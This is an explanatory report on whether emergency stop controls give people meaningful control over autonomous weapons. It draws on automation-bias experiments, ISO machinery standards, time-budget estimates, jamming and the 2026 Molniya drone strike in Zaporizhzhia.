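# Whether an emergency stop control keeps robotic weapons under meaningful human control when operators tend to trust the machine

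## What is a stop control on a weapon, and what is automation bias?

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention (reported in Outlook India, 2026). Many of these weapons have a stop control, which is any device or command that lets a person halt an attack or switch the weapon off after activation. Governments, lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether a stop control is enough to keep such a weapon under human control. Part of the disagreement is about psychology. A stop control works only if somebody uses it, and people who work with a reliable machine tend to go along with it even when it is wrong.

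Suppose a warship's air-defence system has been running for six hours. It tracks everything in the air around the ship, classifies some of the tracks as threats and fires at them without human approval. An operator watches a screen and has a button that stops the system. When the system labels a new track as an incoming missile, the operator has a few seconds to decide whether to press the button, with no evidence beyond what is on the screen. Pressing it could let a real missile hit the ship, while doing nothing could let the system shoot down an airliner it has mislabelled. Whether the operator is in control of the weapon depends partly on what the button does.

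### Four ways of stopping a weapon

The operator might want to abort one engagement, meaning one attack by a weapon on one target. The weapon stops attacking that target but can still attack others. This is the most precise way to stop, but it requires the most from the operator, who has to know which track on the screen is the mistaken target.

A general cease-fire order applies to every weapon in a unit or an area. The weapons begin no new engagements but stay switched on and keep tracking. A commander might give the order after hearing that a friendly aircraft is nearby, without knowing which track it is.

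Deactivation turns the weapon off. A vague suspicion that something is wrong can be reason enough to do so, but the ship then has no automatic defence. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, list the ability to turn a defensive system off as one of the ways people control it today, along with setting its rules of engagement and deciding when to activate it.

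Once a missile has left the launcher, none of this affects it unless someone can recall it or disarm it in flight. Horowitz and Scharre point out that only modern, advanced weapons let a commander abort or redirect a projectile in flight. They argue against a standard set by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group that in 2014 listed "a means for the rapid suspension or abortion of the attack" among its minimum standards. Taken literally, they argue, this would outlaw the sling and stone. They add that people can have effective control over a "fire and forget" missile if they understand beforehand how it will behave.

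The objection is a good one about recall in flight, but it is much weaker against cease-fire orders and deactivation. A slung stone hits one thing, whereas an air-defence system may keep choosing new targets for hours, and a person can stop it between shots.

All four ways of stopping pass through an interface, meaning the screens, buttons and panels that connect the operator to the weapon. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, explains that an interface lets the operator monitor the weapon and deactivate or override it when it fails to perform as expected. The operator of a remotely operated weapon can perceive it only through the interface. A working stop button can therefore still be of little use if the screen gives the operator no reason to press it.

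### What happens when the person does nothing

Military writers classify weapons by the human's position relative to the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target. The easiest way to tell the categories apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

With a **human in the loop**, the weapon attacks only if a person approves, so doing nothing means no attack. Outlook India reported that in June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones that work this way. The operator selects an incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target. This category also includes decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. A 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief says Ukraine's Avengers platform can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, and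 that people validate the targets. That is more than seventy an hour, day and night, which raises doubts about how much validation takes place.

With a **human on the loop**, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it. The US Defense Department calls such weapons "operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems" in Directive 3000.09. The air defences of ships and bases are the standard example. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised systems against incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft, built for attacks that may arrive too fast for a person to respond to each one. Militaries have used these systems for decades without much controversy. A newer example is Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which can destroy an incoming drone without a person approving that intercept.

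With a **human out of the loop**, no person can approve or stop the attack once the weapon is active. A possible example is the Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Outlook India, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that onboard software then picked the target, probably some propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, specialists and an examination of the wreckage, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. The attack may not fit the definition, because the evidence doesn't show whether the crew could still have called the drone off.

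None of the three is an agreed legal category, and a weapon can move from one to another. If an enemy jams the radio link to a supervised drone and the drone carries on, its operator has gone from being on the loop to being out of the loop.

A stop control matters most with a human on the loop, where it may be the last way to prevent an attack on a wrongly labelled target. If the operator is unsure, distracted or asleep, the attack goes ahead, whereas a weapon that needs approval would not fire. The way people assign blame may make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites research in which people consistently blamed harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes were the same. If weapon crews feel the same way, letting a bad shot go ahead will seem safer to them than stopping a good one, which they would have to explain.

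### The emergency stop in industry

Factory engineers have long used emergency stop buttons but do not rely on them heavily. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization's emergency-stop standard (ISO 13850), requires that a single human action trigger the stop, that the stop be available at all times and override the machine's other functions, and that the machine stay stopped until someone deliberately resets it. It classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" that designers must not use as a substitute for safeguarding. The earlier edition from ISO (1996) already described the stop as a backup, and the European Union wrote the same rule into its Machinery Regulation of 2023.

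The reasoning is clearer in ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety. A draft revision, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), tells designers first to remove the hazard through design, then to add guards and protective devices, and then to inform and warn the user about any remaining risk. It lists emergency stops separately, among complementary measures that accompany these steps. The draft notes that measures built in at the design stage are usually more effective than those left to the user. Where a machine cannot stop quickly enough without creating new hazards, or where stopping would not reduce the risk, designers should consider whether an emergency stop is the best solution. The text was not yet final in 2026. DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German standards body's notice of the draft, gave the public until 14 September to comment.

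For weapons this is only an analogy. The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons that fall under the EU's Directive 2021/555, according to a summary by iTeh Standards, a distributor of technical standards. A weapon whose only safeguard was a stop button would not meet the rule for a factory press. But a weapon, like a press, can have other safeguards, such as limits on the types of target it may attack, the area in which it operates and how long it runs. Puscas treats the operator's ability to intervene much as ISO treats the emergency stop, as something to use when the other forms of control falter or the plan no longer fits the situation.

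The analogy fails on a different clause of ISO 13850, which requires an emergency stop to be designed so that nobody needs to weigh the consequences before pressing it. A factory can meet this requirement because a needless stop loses some production. The operator on the warship can't have a button like that, because stopping the defence during a real attack may get people killed. The Cipher Brief makes a related argument about drone swarms, that insisting on human approval for every intercept could cause more casualties than it prevents. The operator therefore has to judge within seconds whether the machine is right before pressing the button, and automation bias distorts this kind of judgement.

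### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka established the term in the 1990s, in research connected with NASA's Ames Research Center on how pilots use automated cockpit aids. They argued that people use the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for looking and thinking for themselves. Pilots stop cross-checking because it takes mental effort and the aid is usually right.

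Automation bias produces two sorts of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, targeting software marks an ambulance as a missile launcher, and the operator approves the strike although the video shows the red cross on its roof. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. For example, an airliner strays into the defended area, the system raises no warning, and the operator, who was waiting for one, doesn't notice. Errors of omission are a problem for stop controls because nothing prompts the operator to use them. With a human on the loop, the operator doesn't approve strikes, so the only sign that they wrongly trusted a label is that they didn't press the stop button.

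Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means monitoring a system too little because one assumes it is working. For example, an operator who has had a month without a false alarm may start checking the raw radar picture once an hour instead of every few minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping, with attention central to both. They also report that automation bias occurs in experts as well as novices.

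Automation bias is trusting a machine more than the evidence warrants, for instance by ignoring contrary evidence on the screen. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and the operator has nothing else to go on, following it is sensible, and the operator who follows it on the hundredth occasion is wrong but not biased. A single bad outcome therefore rarely shows whether the operator was biased. Better machines can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite findings that people made more of these errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy.

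People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, in which they reject an automated system's advice although the evidence favours following it. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own wrong judgement instead. An operator with a stop control can make this error by halting a correct engagement and letting an incoming missile through.

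Because both errors are possible, counting how often people overrule a machine is not enough, and it helps to have three measures:

- The override rate is the share of all machine proposals that people reject or stop.
- The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that people reject or stop.
- The false-stop rate is the share of correct proposals that people reject or stop.

Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and the operator rejects 4 wrong targets and 4 correct ones. The other 6 wrong targets go through. The override rate is 8 per cent (8 of all 100 targets), the catch rate is 40 per cent (4 of the 10 wrong targets) and the false-stop rate is a little over 4 per cent (4 of the 90 correct targets).

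### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a non-governmental campaign organisation, first used the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons, as Horowitz and Scharre recount. The phrase stands for a contested standard that people must have real, informed influence over the use of force, not just a formal role. Article 36 set three requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A human must take a positive action to initiate the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

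A person can fire a weapon without having meaningful control over it. Horowitz and Scharre describe someone who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on, without knowing what the target is or why it is being attacked. Someone given a button that halts the weapon, but no information about when to press it, would also lack meaningful control.

Article 36's second requirement is harder to meet for a weapon with a human on the loop. If "the attack" means each engagement, a stop control fails the requirement, because the human's positive action can only prevent an attack, not begin one. If "the attack" means the whole period for which a commander switches the weapon on, then switching it on is the positive action and the weapon may pass. The phrase fits either reading, and Puscas notes that its theoretical, practical and legal ambiguities remain unresolved.

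On either reading, the operator has to be able to judge the machine's output independently, which automation bias makes harder. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The operator on the warship could have a working button, a clear screen and enough time, and still let the system fire on the airliner because the system has been right all night.

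## When can a stop command still prevent an attack?

A stop command can prevent an attack only if it reaches the weapon while the weapon can still turn away or hold its fire. Before that, the weapon has to select a target and report it, and the report has to reach the operator's screen. The operator then has to notice the report, understand it, decide that the target is wrong and send the command. If any of these steps fails or takes too long, the attack goes ahead.

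### A time budget

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in September 2026 in which a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The ministry wasn't testing a stop control, but the distance is one of the few public figures that help estimate how long an operator would have to stop a drone that had picked the vehicle by itself and attacked from there.

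The first two of the table's three speeds are illustrative, as are all the delays. The third speed is the upper figure for the Geran-3, a Russian attack drone, in Novyny.LIVE's Ukrainian news report *Російські дрони зі ШІ самі знаходять цілі*.

| Seconds | 90 km/h | 180 km/h | 300 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time over 500 m | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Report reaches the screen | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Operator notices it and finds the target | −3 | −3 | −3 |
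| Operator presses the button | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Command reaches the drone | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Drone steers clear | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Left for judgement** | **12** | **2** | **−2** |

In twelve seconds a person can study the video and perhaps spot a red cross on the vehicle's roof. Two seconds is enough to read the machine's label and accept it, so any automation bias the operator has will probably determine whether they stop the attack. At 300 km/h the command arrives too late even if the operator takes no time to think. With these delays, the operator has no time left for judgement at about 225 km/h or above.

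A faster radio would not help much, because halving both transmission delays gains only one second. Locking on from a kilometre away gains between six and twenty seconds, depending on the speed, but at twice the distance the vehicle fills only a quarter of the area in the camera image, which makes an ambulance harder to recognise. Putting more explanation on the screen also has drawbacks. Puscas warns that dashboards showing part of an AI system's process add complexity and can compromise human control. The operator also needs time to read them.

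### One operator, several weapons

Suppose the same operator supervises six of the slow drones and all six lock on to targets at the same time. After the delays for transmission and steering, the operator has 16 seconds to divide among them. If each target takes three seconds to find, four to judge and one to stop, the operator can deal with two. The other four drones attack targets that no one has reviewed.

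If targets appear one after another, the operator can keep up as long as they are at least eight seconds apart. In theory, one person could therefore supervise fifteen drones that each select a target every two minutes, if the targets were evenly spaced and the operator never took a break. In practice, the operator would fall behind with far fewer drones, because targets come in bunches. An enemy can cause this deliberately by sending many aircraft at once to swamp a defence.

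The operator could order a general cease-fire instead, which takes one decision rather than six. But a cease-fire also halts correct engagements, which raises the false-stop rate.

Developers are planning for much larger numbers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs human input only at the last stage, and only "for now", according to the Bulgarian news report *Украински AI*. If all 64 reached that stage within a minute, one operator would have less than a second for each. In January, Chinese state television showed a single soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, though nobody has independently verified the claim, according to Hindustan Times. Reviewing 200 targets at eight seconds each would take almost 27 minutes.

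With a human on the loop, the weapons attack every target that no operator reviews in time. Adding weapons without adding operators therefore weakens a stop control, even if the button, screen and radio all work perfectly, because each operator has more targets to review.

### How long the window stays open

An automatic gun or an interceptor can leave an operator no time to stop an attack. The Cipher Brief describes supervised interceptors that fire within fractions of a second under rules set beforehand. No operator can react to a single engagement at that speed, so the stop control can prevent only the next shot.

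A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, and then dives into it. The operator has much more time to stop the attack, because the drone can keep circling while a person looks at the target. Some designs also let the operator break off the dive up to a set point. If the dive lasts 20 seconds and the drone needs the last three to pull out, the operator has 17 seconds, minus the delays in the table. Public figures for the actual cut-off are scarce. The 500 metres in the Ukrainian tests is the distance at which the drone had to lock on, and the last point at which anyone could call it off would be much closer to the target.

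The time available to stop an attack runs from when the robot selects a target to when it does something irreversible. A ground robot's slow driving lengthens that time only if it has to drive to the target. A robot carrying a bomb at walking pace, about 5 km/h, needs six minutes to cover 500 metres, but one with a machine gun can fire from a distance. According to The Cipher Brief, people remotely controlled the armed ground robots that held Ukrainian front-line positions for 45 days in late 2025.

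If the drones in a swarm assign targets among themselves, then when the operator calls off one drone, another may take over its target. The stop command then has to reach every drone and rule out the target for all of them.

### How jamming removes the stop control

All these windows depend on a working connection. A jammer transmits noise on a drone's radio frequencies so that the receiver cannot pick out the signal. It can block the video to the operator or the stop command to the drone, and the operator may not know whether a command got through. According to Hindustan Times, jamming along the front in Ukraine is so heavy that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets.

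Some countermeasures to jamming keep the operator connected, so a stop command can still reach the drone. Russia was the first to make large-scale use of fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that jammers cannot affect. In 2025 it also began to use mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals.

With onboard targeting, the operator usually finds and designates a target, then software steers the drone through the final seconds, even if jamming has cut the link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Hindustan Times reports that it has become routine in both armies, and by September Ukraine's defence ministry was claiming ten times as many successful AI-guided strikes as at the start of the year.

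Armies have clear reasons to want drones that can fly without a link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a targeting module that costs from $150 and, by the company's own account, raises hit rates two to five times. A drone that flies without a link also doesn't give away its operator's position, and operators have good reason to care about that. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week, when Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, was attacking far behind the front.

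With last-mile autonomy, a person still chooses the target before the drone steers itself through the final approach. Outlook India makes the more general point that resistance to jamming doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous. But once the link is gone, nobody can call off the attack if a family walks up to the target vehicle in the last ten seconds. During those seconds the drone resembles a fire-and-forget missile, and the remaining human control consists of the operator's choice of target and any limits the crew set before launch.

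### What should a weapon do when the link fails?

Designers have to settle this in advance. The weapon can carry on with the attack, hold, return or destroy itself.

A weapon that keeps operating after it loses contact with its operator remains militarily useful. But an enemy can then cut off the human supervisor by jamming the link, and the stop control is most likely to be unavailable where the fighting is heaviest.

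A weapon that holds stops attacking and waits for the link to come back. A drone would circle and a ground robot would stand still, which runs down the battery and makes either one easier to hit. For an air-defence gun, holding means leaving its own side undefended, so an attacker would only have to jam it first. (A crew on the same ship as the gun can avoid the problem by using a cable.)

A weapon that returns is out of the fight for a while, and it needs enough fuel for the trip and a way to navigate if the enemy is also jamming satellite signals. It may also bring a live warhead back to the crew or lead the enemy to them.

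Self-destruction keeps the weapon out of enemy hands but drops fragments on anyone below. The financial loss depends on the weapon. The cheapest one-way attack drones cost about $400, according to The Cipher Brief, whereas the uncrewed jets that the US Air Force ordered into production in June 2026 have a target cost of nearly $30 million each. Militaries will not want those jets to destroy themselves whenever they lose radio contact.

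If a weapon holds, returns or self-destructs when it loses its link, an enemy with a good jammer can defeat it without firing a shot. This is the main reason for letting it continue without the link.

US policy leans the other way, at least for attacks that have gone off course. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) explains that, under the 2012 text of Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement consistently with its operator's intentions should terminate it or seek further input from the operator before continuing. With the link down, the weapon can't seek input, so it would have to terminate. But the rule may not require a drone to stop if it stays locked on to the vehicle its operator designated, because it is arguably still doing what the operator intended.

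That suggests a workable default, in which a weapon that loses contact continues its attack only if a person has designated that particular target. This would permit last-mile autonomy, where the weapon cannot be recalled for the final few seconds. A weapon that selects its own targets would have to break off every time it lost contact, which armies that expect heavy jamming would find hard to accept.

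### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 apparently had no control link. Ukraine had seen the type a few days earlier. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advised the defence minister, reported that a Russian drone with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had hit a Ukrainian site, according to the Romanian news report *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* from Digi24. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam. It carries up to 5 kg of explosive and has a range of 30 to 60 km, according to 24 Kanal's Ukrainian report *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*, in which Beskrestnov describes mass use of the autonomous version around Zaporizhzhia.

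On 6 July about half a dozen of these drones flew towards the city, none of them transmitting radio signals. Their operators had sent them to a petrol station 14 km from the front line without designating a target there. The software on one drone then chose a target, most likely the station's propane tanks, a type of object it had been trained to recognise. On the way, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck the wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

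Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, died. Glavcom's *Російський дрон вдарив по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, a Ukrainian report from the first hours, cites the head of the regional administration, who counted two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The third victim died later.

The New York Times published the investigation behind this account on 24 August, drawing on Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and the forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. The investigators found video cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator. Two of the drones each contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer sold to students and developers. The computers were unencrypted, so the investigators could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that specified which kinds of object to attack. Nvidia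 identified the modules from photographs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians.

Almost all of this evidence comes from one side in the war, and Nvidia confirmed only the hardware, not what the software did. The claim that the drone was aiming at the propane tanks is an inference. The lack of antennas in the wreckage is firmer evidence, because it is a physical fact and fits with the drone's radio silence in flight. It also strongly suggests that the crew could not have called the drone off. If the investigators are right, no person had control of the drone after launch.

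An antenna might have allowed a crew to stop the attack. At an illustrative 90 km/h, the 14 km flight from the front line takes more than nine minutes, enough time to cancel the whole attack if somebody had seen people near the station. Once the software had picked out the tanks, the crew would have had only seconds. The final error was in flying rather than recognition, so an operator who checked only the target label would have had no reason to stop the drone before it hit the wrong building.

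Zaporizhzhia cannot interrupt the software from outside, so the city has tried to block the drones and confuse their image recognition. Tom's Hardware reports that its defences include roughly 240 miles of anti-drone netting, and plastic sheeting set at odd angles around propane tanks. On 29 October Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to the president, told Novyny.LIVE that observers were recording dozens of attacks a day in the Zaporizhzhia sector by Molniyas with this technology. He also said a crew can set the drone in advance to find a railway line, follow it until a train appears, and hit the locomotive. Both claims come from one Ukrainian official, and the daily figure has no independent confirmation.

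### A developer's claim about ten Ukrainian drones

Ukraine may have done something similar two years earlier, although the evidence is much thinner. In June 2026 Kokhanovskyy, the developer of the 64-drone battery, told New Scientist about a test with ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They flew 3 to 5 km towards the front in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked them. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relays his remark that there was no connection to the drones and no video. The ten-minute flight would have given the unit ample time to call off the attack, but it had no way to send the drones a stop command.

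The unit later sent piloted drones to check the results. The drones found a couple of dead soldiers and a truck, and the unit concluded that the ten quadcopters had hit them. No footage of the attacks exists. *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* (2026), a Polish article from OKO.press, reports that Kokhanovskyy was not there and that Ukraine's defence and foreign ministries did not answer questions about the test. On a battlefield full of other drones, bodies found afterwards are weak evidence of which weapon killed the soldiers.

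Ukrainian defence officials at the same press event said that their country bans using AI for the final step of an attack on a human target, according to the Slovenian report *Potrjeno* (2026). Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as defence minister, later told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

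## How often do people override a machine that is wrong?

The rate varies widely between experiments. Students in a 1999 flight simulation followed about two-thirds of a computer's wrong instructions, while West Point cadets in 2025 switched to an AI's wrong answer about one time in twelve. Much of the difference comes from what people can see for themselves. They tend to keep their own judgement when they have good evidence in view and give it up when they are relying on a fading memory. But driving experiments show that people can see a problem and still not intervene. In one, more than a quarter of the drivers looked straight at an obstacle and still let the car hit it.

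### The early laboratory work

The founding experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), used a simulated aircraft, not weapons. It compared people who flew with a computer aid to people who flew without one. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The aid monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. It was highly reliable but not perfect. The instruments were always right, so students could check the aid against them at any time.

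When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event on the instruments 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the instruments contradicted, students followed it 65 per cent of the time and caught the error in the other 35 per cent of cases.

This result is easier to interpret than most later ones because the experiment had an unaided group. Both groups faced the same events, so the extra misses came from having the aid, not from the difficulty of the task. *Automation*, a report on what appears to be the same experiment, notes that the aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly.

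Military studies followed in the 2000s. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, was studying how operators redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight. In 2004 she argued that a computer-generated solution discourages people from looking for information that contradicts it, especially under time pressure. Her paper is more useful for explaining why people fail to override a machine that is wrong than for estimating how often they do.

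In a controlled test published in 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 participants act as commanders and match friendly units to enemy targets, using software that was right in either 60 or 80 per cent of cases. Correct advice made them faster, but wrong advice made them less accurate. With the more reliable software, accuracy fell further when the software recommended a decision than when it only organised the information. The sample was small, and even the more reliable software was much less accurate than any a navy would knowingly put in charge of its air defence.

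### Advice about whether to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone mission to test whether people are more careful when deciding whether to kill someone. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had, with no time limit, and rate their confidence. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile.

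The robot disagreed with the participant in a random half of cases, whatever the right answer was. It had introduced itself as fallible and stressed that the final decision was the participant's.

In the first experiment, 135 people worked with a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. In the second experiment, 423 people did the same task online. When the robot disagreed, they reversed in 67.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41.3 per cent, which is worse than chance. Participants changed their decisions to fire about as often as their identifications. When the robot agreed, almost everybody kept their first answer.

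The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed their decisions in 65.1 per cent of cases with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and in 67.9 per cent with the talking humanoid.

These rates are very high, largely because of the task. The evidence was no longer on the screen when the robot disagreed, and nobody told participants that the robot was guessing. They put their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable for someone who half-remembers a symbol to defer to a partner they think is the better judge. Participants who kept to their answer had been more confident from the start, averaging about 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

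An operator who can study live video of a target is better placed than these participants were, but one who glanced at the target for a second, among a dozen others, may not be.

The stakes may have mattered. People who first identified civilians were less willing to reverse their decision than people who first identified enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

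### Nine thousand adults and 236 cadets

In another series of experiments, people could usually work out the right answer from what they saw. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then classified ten more aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. After participants gave their first answer for an aircraft, an adviser usually offered an opinion, and they could keep or change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, but the advice was actually right or wrong at random.

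Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the trials with advice. This rate is lower than those in the drone experiment, partly because it includes trials in which the adviser agreed with them. If almost nobody changed their answer after agreement, participants did so in a little under half of the trials in which the adviser disagreed. A change was not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right.

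People with the least experience of AI switched in about 20 per cent of the trials with AI advice. The rate rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate what they know. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more often than those who got every round right, in over 25 per cent of trials with AI advice compared with 18 per cent.

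Participants got an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, which is barely better than guessing. Many had little reason to prefer their own answer, so the 23 per cent is better evidence about untrained people than about weapon crews.

Kahn and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Each person again classified ten aircraft. The rates at which people followed or rejected advice cover only the easier trials, in which they could see the aircraft's features well enough to check the advice.

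| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice (descriptive tables) | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
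| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates. The rates in the descriptive tables cover every trial in which the participant got advice (2,072 for the cadets and 6,254 for the civilians). The rates in the main text are about half as high, and Kahn and colleagues do not explain why. The table rates are safer to quote, because the number of trials behind them is clear and the civilian rate matches the 23 per cent in the original survey. In both sets, the cadets switched roughly 60 per cent as often as the civilians.

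The two pairs of rates for following wrong advice are easier to reconcile. The lower pair appears to be a share of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong in about half of them, the rate roughly doubles when only wrong advice is counted. The higher pair is the relevant one for a stop control, and it implies that cadets caught wrong advice around 92 per cent of the time and civilians around 82 per cent. These figures are probably too high, because people whose first answer was already wrong could agree with the AI's wrong advice without switching, and so were not counted as following it.

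The cadets also responded to how reliable the adviser was said to be. According to the main text, they switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Among the civilians the difference was negligible. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' behaviour as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment both advisers were wrong equally often. Cadets who rely on a description will be misled if it is wrong, and a manufacturer has an interest in making its system sound well tested.

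It is uncertain how much of the gap comes from military training. The cadets were better at recognising the aircraft, though the difference in following wrong advice remained after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores. The civilians also answered in 2022, when far fewer people had knowingly used an AI system than in 2025, when the cadets answered. Men made up 72 per cent of the cadets and 43 per cent of the civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference.

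### Labels in a shooting task

In an Australian experiment that more closely resembled firing a weapon, 81 trainee officers acted as gunners protecting soldiers from a shelter 500 metres away (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger appeared and produced a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee either clicked a mouse to fire or let the clip run out. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software puts on a screen, and some of those labels were wrong.

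The labels had no statistically significant effect. In the clear clips, the trainees decided correctly 78.6 per cent of the time with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with none and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected the scenes were too easy, so they darkened and blurred the clips and ran a second round with new participants. The highest score in that round, 72.2 per cent, came with the wrong labels, which suggests differences of this size are noise.

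The object in the stranger's hand mattered far more. In the clear clips with military clothing and a wrong label, the statistical model puts the chance of a correct decision at 94 per cent for a rifle and 32 per cent for an oddly shaped camera. In other words, most trainees would shoot the person with the camera. A correct label did not help, because the model shows no difference between correct and wrong labels in those clips. (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take another of their results to mean that the trainees hesitated to fire, which is hard to square with this one.)

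This is some evidence against the idea that people believe whatever a machine shows them, but it is limited. Only 27 people took part in the blurred round, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Many trainees found the clips slow, and many stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. Users would lose trust just as fast in a real system that was wrong as often as these labels, but they would not get the same warning from a system that was right for months.

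### When the machine acts unless someone stops it

In the Australian experiment, nothing happened unless the trainee fired. A weapon with a human on the loop fires unless the person stops it, and the closest tests of that situation were done with cars.

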